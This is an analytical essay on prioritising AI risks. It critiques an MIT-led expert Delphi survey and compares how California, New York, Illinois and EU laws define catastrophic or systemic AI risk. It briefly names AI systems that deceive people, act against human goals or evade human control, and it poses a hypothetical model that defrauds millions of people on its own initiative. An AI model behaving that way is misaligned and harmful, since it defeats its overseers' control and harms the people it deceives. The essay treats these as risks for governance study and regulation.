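In the *Delphi method*, researchers ask experts the same questions in several rounds, keep the answers anonymous, and show everyone the group's answers between rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for prominent experts to sway the others, and repetition lets people who misread a question correct their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the panellists saw charts of one another's ratings and read the written comments, along with summaries written with a language model's help.

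Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds.

Panellists rated 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 24 include discrimination, fraud, job losses and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Panellists rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated lack of transparency and 34 rated environmental harm.

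For each risk, a panellist divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The researchers described the levels in ten areas. Three of them show how the scale works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
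| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

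The other seven areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, civil rights and privacy.

Everyone answered for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures aimed at AI. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

To compare risks, the researchers numbered the severity levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and averaged them, weighting each level by its probability. They call the result *expected severity*. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the results, illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical risk. Suppose the panel gives it a 20 per cent chance of negligible harm, 30 of minor, 30 of substantial, 15 of severe and 5 of catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number by its probability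 gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to an expected severity of 2.55.

### What the panel expected

These five risks had the highest expected severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Expected severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 |
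| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system acting against human goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI systems inadvertently generate or spread.

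The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. The intervals show roughly how much an average would have changed if the researchers had drawn a different set of similar experts, but not how far the experts might be from the truth. All five intervals overlap, and the expected severities differ by only 0.05 points, so the order of these five risks is a poor basis for a budget.

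Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. With these mitigations, the probability of catastrophe stayed above 5 per cent for all 24 risks and above 10 per cent for five of them. It was 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11 per cent for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment.

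MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding these figures together, because the categories overlap and the risks may interact. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but only 10 per cent if they all depended on the same underlying event. The panel did not estimate how closely the risks are connected, so its figures are compatible with either result.

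Some entries on the list overlap. An AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon, for example, plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Other entries are more causes of harm than harms. Under "competitive dynamics", one panellist listed a teenager's suicide that followed long conversations with ChatGPT, reasoning that competition pushes companies to build chatbots that keep users talking. Another refused to treat lack of transparency as a serious risk in itself, because its consequences appear elsewhere on the list. An institute that gave every entry its own team could therefore have two teams working to prevent the same event, or no team responsible for a cause that several events share.

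### The same risks in a different order

Expected severity gives each step on the scale equal weight, although the steps differ greatly in lives or money lost. In MIT FutureTech's made-up example, the 5 per cent chance of catastrophe contributes 0.25 to the score of 2.55, or about a tenth. Converting the levels into dollars, using the lowest loss in each band, gives an expected loss of just over $5 billion, with more than 99 per cent of it coming from the chance of catastrophe.

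The real rankings also change when risks are ordered by their chance of catastrophe instead of their average severity. The panel gave AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals, about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8 per cent for false information. But false information ranks fifth by average severity, and misalignment is not in the top five. Ranking by average severity favours risks that will very probably do moderate damage, so someone writing a law about catastrophes would want the ranking by chance of catastrophe.

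A third list, MIT's online chart *Severity Rankings*, sorts risks by how much mitigation reduces their expected severity. Mitigation also lowers the probability of catastrophe. For competitive dynamics, that probability drops by 10 percentage points to 7 per cent, so the risk at the top of the severity table is not among those that remain above 10 per cent. Misalignment drops by 8 points to 9 per cent. Environmental harm, which is not in the severity table, ends up level with weapons.

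*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers three possible reasons for the larger falls: panellists may think those risks are easier to reduce, mitigations may already be under way, or the risks may have started higher. A higher starting point can't explain everything, since competitive dynamics started lower than power centralisation and fell further. The written comments suggest that some panellists saw competition as tractable. One proposed that developers form a mutual insurance company, which would give them a reason to police one another, and thought small nudges from government could help. On power centralisation, by contrast, a panellist observed that the companies building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the trend hard to reverse.

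The choice of list affects how a government divides its staff. The table below takes five risks and shares out 100 posts among them in proportion to three of the study's measures:

| Risk | By chance of catastrophe under business as usual | By fall with mitigation | By chance remaining after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 22 | 20 | 23 |
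| Power centralisation | 19 | 16 | 22 |
| Misalignment | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Competitive dynamics | 18 | 23 | 14 |

Competitive dynamics gets 23 staff posts on one measure and 14 on another. The larger number makes sense if the new staff will carry out the mitigation themselves. If companies and other agencies would do that work anyway, the new staff should work on the remaining risk, and 14 is closer to the right number. The intervals are too wide for differences of one or two posts to be meaningful.

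None of these columns accounts for cost, because the panel did not rate particular measures or estimate their cost. The researchers kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short to avoid anchoring people on numbers, and they accept that panellists may have imagined different policies. In the comments, one panellist assumed mandatory testing before release and government control of computing power, while another assumed that the measures would address safety and leave competition law alone. A third objected to the phrase "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts costs on safety in the nuclear industry. Part of the gap between the scenarios therefore reflects the policies that panellists had in mind.

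For the fourth list, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent), disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6 per cent each). "Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer agree on basic facts because each sees different AI-generated misinformation. Competitive dynamics did not make this top five.

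Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that panellists may have chosen whatever was most vivid outside their own field, or that they cared about something the severity scale misses. One panellist chose overreliance because it develops silently and is extremely difficult to reverse once institutions depend on it. Another chose loss of human agency because they expected others to neglect it while there was still time to act. Irreversibility and neglect are good reasons for an institute to work on a problem, but likelihood times impact measures neither. A drafter who cares about them should score them separately, so that readers can see how much they changed the order.

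Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation are in the panel's top five by both severity and concern, and all three stay above 10 per cent with mitigation. The first two would appear on any list from the catastrophic-risk conception. Power centralisation belongs to the systemic-accountability conception, and an institute that works only on weapons and cyberattacks would have to explain why it left out a risk that these experts ranked so close to them.

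### A million deaths or $100 billion

The figure of 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities covers outcomes that are catastrophic in any of the ten areas. These include a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses, power cuts across several countries, or a total surveillance state. The figure is easy to misread as the chance of a million deaths alone, which the researchers did not ask for.

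Placing a million deaths and $100 billion at the same level implies a price of $100,000 per death. Governments that compare lives with money often use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one death on average. This figure doesn't price any particular person's life, and it is little help in judging how much worse it would be for a million people to die at once.

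The study's thresholds of a million deaths and $100 billion are equivalent if a life is valued at $100,000. At any higher value, the financial threshold is easier to cross. At $5 million per life, for example, a million deaths correspond to $5 trillion, 50 times the financial threshold, while $100 billion corresponds to 20,000 deaths. California's SB 53 pairs a threshold of $1 billion in damage with one of 50 deaths or serious injuries, which works out to $20 million per person.

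The study's scale is also inconsistent. The "substantial" level pairs 1 casualty with $1 million and 99 casualties with $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. The top of the "severe" level pairs a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but the researchers raised it to $100 billion after six people tested the survey, because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. That left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panellist asked which box to use for them.

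A low financial threshold raises the probabilities of risks that mainly cost money. As one panellist pointed out, if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 a year lose their jobs for a year, the loss is $100 billion. That counts as catastrophic on the scale, even if the engineers soon find other work and the country gets richer overall.

The time period causes a similar problem. In MIT FutureTech's wording, panellists estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk "over the next 5 years". A panellist could take this to mean harm from one event or the total from many smaller ones. Several comments treat the $100 billion threshold as $20 billion a year and say that cyberattacks or AI-enabled scams have already passed it. Someone who reads the question that way should put the probability of catastrophic cybercrime near 100 per cent. Another panellist with the same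 beliefs about cybercrime might say 2 per cent if they were thinking of a single attack. The panel's average would then combine answers to two different questions.

The scale may err in the opposite direction for political harms. It puts an authoritarian takeover at the same level as a loss of $100 million, and some companies lose more than that in a month. The researchers acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also say that comparing deaths with voter suppression involves difficult judgements, but that they used the best available scale because the alternative was to leave such harms out.

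These faults don't cancel out, because they affect different risks. Raising the financial threshold to $5 trillion would probably lower the figures for fraud and unemployment a good deal, and those for biological weapons less. We can't tell by how much from the published averages, because panellists gave one set of probabilities per risk and did not divide it among the ten areas. Anyone repeating the exercise should ask about deaths, money and political harm separately, and check whether panellists mean one event or a five-year total. Readers could then decide for themselves how to weigh lives against dollars.

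### Who answered, and whether to believe them

People who worry about AI are more likely to spend years studying its risks and to answer a long survey about them. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. The researchers acknowledge that these volunteers may be more concerned than other experts, and that people who rate only their own specialism may be especially pessimistic about it.

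The panel was also concentrated in North America and Europe, where 79 per cent of those who gave a region were based. Three panellists were in Latin America or the Caribbean and two were in Africa. Universities employed 102 panellists, while 12 worked in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. Many panellists are also listed as authors on the paper, but the researchers say that they collected every answer anonymously and that nobody with a competing interest took part in the design or analysis. They also say that Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which paid for the study and reviewed its design, had no influence over the results.

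A more serious objection is that the panellists have no record of being *calibrated*. A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 20 per cent likely happen about one time in five. Earlier research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters* (people with a history of accurate predictions) do. The researchers chose specialists anyway, because they doubted that generalists could tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it doesn't help much with the percentages, because someone who doubles every probability will still get the order right.

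Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports tournament forecasts of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, and about 3 per cent for human extinction from AI this century. But the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, 800 times the panel's threshold, with no alternative threshold in dollars, so both groups could be right. The researchers add that their results are within "an order of magnitude" of those on forecasting platforms, and cite a Metaculus question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a platform estimate of about 2 per cent would still count as agreement with the panel's 21.5 per cent.

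Averages can also hide what most people think. If nine of ten experts put the probability of a risk at 2 per cent and the other puts it at 80, the mean is almost 10 per cent. The study reports means, and its panellists disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe. One put the probability of catastrophic harm from governance failure at 40 per cent. The researchers think the Delphi method exposes these disagreements without resolving them. They suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together, might resolve them better.

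The finding that all 24 risks stay above 5 per cent, even with mitigation, deserves particular suspicion. One of the 24 is the welfare of AI systems themselves. The scale had no column for harm to an AI system, so the researchers told panellists to adapt the column on human rights, and several said that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The group's average came out above 5 per cent even though one panellist was more than 99.999 per cent sure that this risk was nothing. People dividing 100 points among five boxes may tend to leave a few in each, and one panellist wondered how much bias lay behind everyone's shifts of a round 5 or 10 points. If the form of the survey adds a few points to every estimate, this matters much more for a risk at 6 per cent than for one at 21.

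The researchers describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They describe their 10 per cent line as a reference level, and small changes to the scale could move risks across it. Their conclusions are bolder. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, calls a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk. The paper supports the same claim with American guidelines on dam safety. Neil Thompson, who directs the research group at MIT, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear and aviation industries would not tolerate risks at that level either.

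The comparison is unfair because engineers can inspect a dam, calculate the load it will bear and examine how similar dams have failed, whereas the panel's 10 per cent rests on no comparable evidence. Ordinary scams could also count towards that figure if their harms were added together. A weaker argument still works. Even if the panel is ten times too pessimistic about dangerous capabilities and the true figure is about 2 per cent, a harm of a million deaths would mean an expected toll of more than 20,000 lives over five years, which would justify a large public programme. If the harm is $100 billion in lost wages, the case is much less urgent. How much governments should spend therefore depends at least as much on which catastrophe the panellists had in mind as on how likely they thought it was.

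### Preparing without a ranking

If the probability estimates are this weak, an official can put some of the budget into *resilience*, meaning measures that help no matter which risk turns out to be real. The official doesn't have to settle how likely each risk is before funding them. For example, a hospital that keeps paper records and practises working without computers will cope better with an AI-assisted cyberattack, a faulty software update or a power cut.

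One panellist made this argument about cyberattacks by comparing them with earthquakes. People in earthquake zones can't prevent the shaking, but they build so that less falls down and they get better at rebuilding. On this view, countries should expect some AI-assisted attacks to succeed and prepare to detect them quickly and recover. Even with this preparation, the panellist expected losses to remain catastrophic, though each attack would do less lasting damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests societal adaptation, limits on deployment and a moratorium on developing the most advanced systems as responses to a risk that seems catastrophic but that nobody knows how to mitigate.

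Resilience still requires some ranking. An official who can fund either paper records or stocks of protective equipment has to guess whether cyberattacks or engineered diseases are the greater danger. Resilience also works only when something survives to recover. Better backups can't bring back people killed in a pandemic, and a country can't easily rebuild its courts once an authoritarian government controls them. The approach also does little for the kidney patients, who need someone to correct the formula.

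Before estimating any probabilities, an official could therefore sort the risks by whether people can recover from them. Fraud and most cyberattacks would be covered mainly by the resilience budget, where a mistaken estimate wastes some money but leaves time to correct it. Engineered pathogens and permanent concentrations of power would be assigned to prevention, where the official has to act on poor estimates because the harm could occur before better ones are available.

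## Writing the chosen risk into law

An official who has decided that harm from engineered pathogens should be prevented still needs a legal text that a company's lawyers can apply to a particular model. Its drafters must choose which harms to name, how large those harms must be, and which companies have duties because of them. American state legislators wrote four such texts between 2024 and 2026. Three of them define the danger in almost the same words, while the European Union defined it very differently.

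### California's first attempt

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with limited human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A catch-all clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a developer could not tell whether 20 deaths would qualify.

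The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, and cost more than $100 million. It also regulated computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have owed a duty of reasonable care and could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The state's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce that ban before anyone was hurt.

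Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored how a system was used, including whether it handled sensitive data or critical decisions, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

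### A lighter duty for the same models

Newsom asked a group of experts for that evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions that June. Its near-term priorities were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) quotes a warning against thresholds based on "developer-level properties", such as the number of employees, which might miss important companies. The experts thought the "most attractive option" might be training computation, the kind of threshold the governor had criticised.

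In SB 53, the legislators kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, dropped the $100 million cost test, and added a test of annual revenue, which applies to the developer rather than the model. Any company that trains a model above the computation threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report about each new model. The main duty, to publish and follow a safety framework, applies only to a "large" frontier developer, which is one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The framework describes which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

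The duty changed far more than the coverage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

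Legislators had narrowed SB 53 further before passing it, to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the computation threshold and dropped compulsory audits. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above the new revenue threshold.

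SB 53 addresses surprisingly few of the objections in the veto message. It does not cover small, specialised models. The legislators conceded this in their findings, which AGORA reproduces, writing that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might then need another law. SB 53 also makes no distinction between a model that sorts photographs and one that helps to run a hospital. It does meet the objection about stringent standards, because it sets hardly any. A defender could reply that a disclosure law promises the public less control and so creates less false security. Even so, the lighter duty probably did more than any change in scope to make the bill acceptable.

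### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's or to veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

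The act as first signed identified developers by their spending on computation. Legislators had promised to replace that test with the $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, also repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, uses the same definition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Act will almost certainly apply to developers who operate in Illinois and are already covered by California's or New York's law. The Act's main addition is a compulsory independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as a first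 among the states.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE as amended (from January 2027) | SB 315 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | "Mass casualties", undefined; or, except for weapons, $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
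| Listed causes | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a model under limited oversight; other harms as grave | Expert-level help with weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful oversight; a model evading control | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Coverage threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, or a covered model that someone retrained with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duty only above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
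| Core duty | Take reasonable care; be able to shut the model down; do not release it at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a more detailed safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit, both from 2028 |

The word "detailed" in New York's column reflects a small but useful change. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of outside testers and the security of model weights, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A framework that only states good intentions on a subject, which might pass in California, would be hard to defend in New York.

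One of the ten subjects is how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous. A company might, for example, set the threshold at the point where novices using the model get further with a recipe for a pathogen than novices using a search engine. The three laws therefore define how large a catastrophe must be but let each company decide how likely one must be before it acts. A company that tolerated a 1 per cent chance of 51 deaths could apparently comply, as long as its framework described that rule honestly and the company followed it.

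### More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion

All three laws now set the threshold at "more than 50" deaths or serious injuries, but earlier versions set it higher. New York's 2025 text used 100, and SB 53 used more than 100 in July 2025, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's early text also had a narrower test of cause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that the New York text required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, while California's law requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk. A developer who thought a bioweapons attack was possible but unlikely could have escaped the early New York test more easily.

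Summaries of these laws can misstate or omit parts of the definition of catastrophic risk, so they are not a safe substitute for the text. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the threshold as "50 or more" people and lists help with weapons, serious crimes and loss of control as if each were a catastrophic risk in itself. The Assembly committee's September analysis opens with a summary that mentions "more than 50 deaths" but omits injuries. The wording that legislators passed sets the casualty threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and requires the harm to come from one of the listed causes.

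When legislators halved the number of people and left the dollar figure alone, they doubled the property damage treated as equivalent to one casualty, from $10 million to $20 million. Casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths, so an incident with no deaths and 51 serious injuries qualifies, and the $20 million is not the price of a life. The figure is still well above the $5 million value of a statistical life used earlier as an illustration, so these laws set a relatively lower bar for casualties than for property damage, whereas the expert panel's severity scale had the opposite bias.

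The thresholds are alternatives, and the laws have no rule for combining them. Suppose a cyberattack kills 40 people and destroys property worth $900 million. Counting each death as $20 million would bring the total to $1.7 billion, yet the attack meets neither threshold. It would still meet neither if it also cut the market value of the company that owned the property by $5 billion, because a fall in share prices doesn't count as damage.

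### The European definition

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't set a threshold for this effect in deaths or euros. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, for example from one model into hundreds of products that other companies build on it.

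The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, has high-impact capabilities, but the developer can present evidence that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing a systemic risk, after considering factors such as its capabilities and number of users. If a model is designated, or the presumption stands, its developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks, whatever the developer's revenue.

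A company that reads "society as a whole" in a statute still doesn't know what to test on Monday morning. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is supposed to answer that. Signing it is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act. Every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class must assess four risks:

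- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

The first three are close to California's list. California's law has nothing that corresponds to manipulation, which might change an election without injuring anybody.

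Beyond those four, signatories must look for other systemic risks that their model might pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power. Each signatory judges whether any of these risks is serious enough, and specific enough to its model, to need a full assessment. A signatory must therefore consider discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

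The drafters had argued over this for months. An earlier draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that signatories could consider. Civil society groups protested, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act wrote to the Commission that the draft was indirectly narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed on. They had a good textual argument, because the act's definition puts fundamental rights on equal terms with public security.

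The same definition also supports the other side, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, and a crude scoring formula can discriminate as effectively as GPT-5. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants also depends heavily on how an employer uses it, which its developer may never see. Both points are weaker for a general-purpose model that thousands of employers use, because a single bias in the model could affect applicants at all of them. Only the model's developer is well placed to find such a bias, which is a reason to require every developer to at least test for it.

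### Four cases

Four invented cases show how the definitions apply. The last column covers only the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | EU systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot deepens one user's despair and the user dies | No | No | Only as part of a wider risk to mental health |
| A model carries out 20 separate cyberattacks that kill 49 people each | Probably, if the targets are critical infrastructure | No single attack qualifies, but the risk of a worse one does | Yes |
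| A biased hiring tool screens millions of applicants | No | No | Only if the developer of the underlying model identifies the risk |
| A cheap model gives expert help with pathogens | No | No | Only if the Commission designates the model |

Like the teenager's case, the single death falls outside SB 53 but is covered by SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law. Under the European Code, one death is not a systemic risk, but a chatbot's tendency to deepen despair in millions of conversations could be if the developer identified it as one.

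The 20 attacks kill 980 people, but none kills more than 50. The three state laws refer to a "single incident" without defining it, so if the same model attacked 20 hospitals over one weekend, a court might treat the attacks as one incident. Legislators avoided this problem in SB 1047 by writing "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". The example also depends on each attack killing 49 people and seriously injuring at most one other, since two serious injuries would bring the total to 51.

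More importantly, the laws define a risk that a developer has to assess in advance. A developer who can foresee attacks that kill 49 people can hardly rule out one that kills 51, so the framework should cover such attacks whatever the eventual toll. The threshold matters much more for harms that reliably stay small in each case, however often they happen. Suppose a model, acting on its own, tricks two million people out of $1,000 each. Theft by false pretence is on California's list and the losses total $2 billion, but each theft may count as a separate incident.

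The hiring tool might wrongly reject 100,000 people without meeting any American definition, because discrimination is not a listed cause. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, defend handling discrimination separately, since a policy on algorithmic discrimination concerns different systems and actors and so merits its own test of who is covered. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be useless for hiring, where a small statistical model can do the damage. Colorado's law on consequential decisions applies to hiring, and the EU AI Act has separate rules for recruitment systems. In a state with no such law, applicants have only the protection of older discrimination law.

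Newsom worried about dangerous models that are cheap to train. Suppose a small company spends 10²⁴ operations training a model on virology papers. This is a hundredth of the American threshold, so the company has no duties under any of the three state laws, even if its own tests show that the model could help a novice kill thousands. California's whistleblower protections reach slightly further, because they refer to foundation models in general. An employee who handles safety at a frontier developer is protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from one of its smaller models, but an employee of the small company is not, because that company is not a frontier developer.

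California's legislators did close a related gap in SB 1047 when they wrote SB 53. Both bills exclude harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere. SB 1047 counted any source other than a covered model, so the developer of a large model could have claimed the exclusion by showing that a small, free model already gave the same information. SB 53 counts only sources other than foundation models, such as library books or websites.

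### How high the harm threshold should be

One argument for a high threshold is that it helps safety teams focus. A team that has to look for attacks with more than 50 casualties can recruit virologists and security specialists and design tests for those attacks, whereas a team told to prevent all harm may end up with a long questionnaire. But most of this benefit comes from the law's list of causes rather than the casualty number. A model that can help someone kill 51 people with a pathogen can probably help kill 11, so the team would run much the same tests if the threshold were 10.

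Which companies have to comply also depends far more on the thresholds for training compute and revenue than on the threshold for deaths. Few developers have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year.

A high casualty threshold may also help a bill survive the kind of serious resistance that legislators met in Sacramento and Albany, because a law that deals only with mass death is hard to oppose in public. The history of SB 53 offers little support for this argument. Its threshold fell from 100 people to 50 in the same months that legislators were narrowing the rest of the bill to satisfy its opponents. Audits, penalties and the number of companies covered seem to have mattered more in those negotiations, so a drafter who wants a lower casualty figure may be able to get one by conceding on other provisions.

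Critics are only partly right that a high threshold makes the law act too late, because a developer must assess its model before release, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The criticism applies better to warning signs. California's legislators limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so a developer need not report stolen weights until somebody is hurt. A single injury is then enough to require a report, which is far below the harm threshold of more than 50 casualties. Drafters can apply this pattern more widely by setting a high threshold for expensive preventive duties and a low one for reporting incidents to the authorities.

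The stronger objection is about harm that is spread out. Nobody has to assess the $2 billion fraud above if each theft counts separately, although the total is twice the threshold. One remedy is to add up all incidents within, say, 12 months that share a cause. Without the shared-cause requirement, unrelated accidents would count too, and a model with hundreds of millions of users will sooner or later have some connection with 51 of them. This change would cover the 20 attacks and the fraud, but not the hiring tool, which needs a different list of causes.

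### Computation as a stand-in for danger

Legislators use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a proxy for capability because more computation has generally produced more capable models, and because a developer can work out the figure early. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer therefore knows before renting any chips that the model will be well above the European threshold and just below the American one.

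A model has to exist before anyone can test it for dangerous skills. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it has to favour tests that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Computation meets all three criteria fairly well. Assessing whether a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a pathogen takes specialists, who may disagree.

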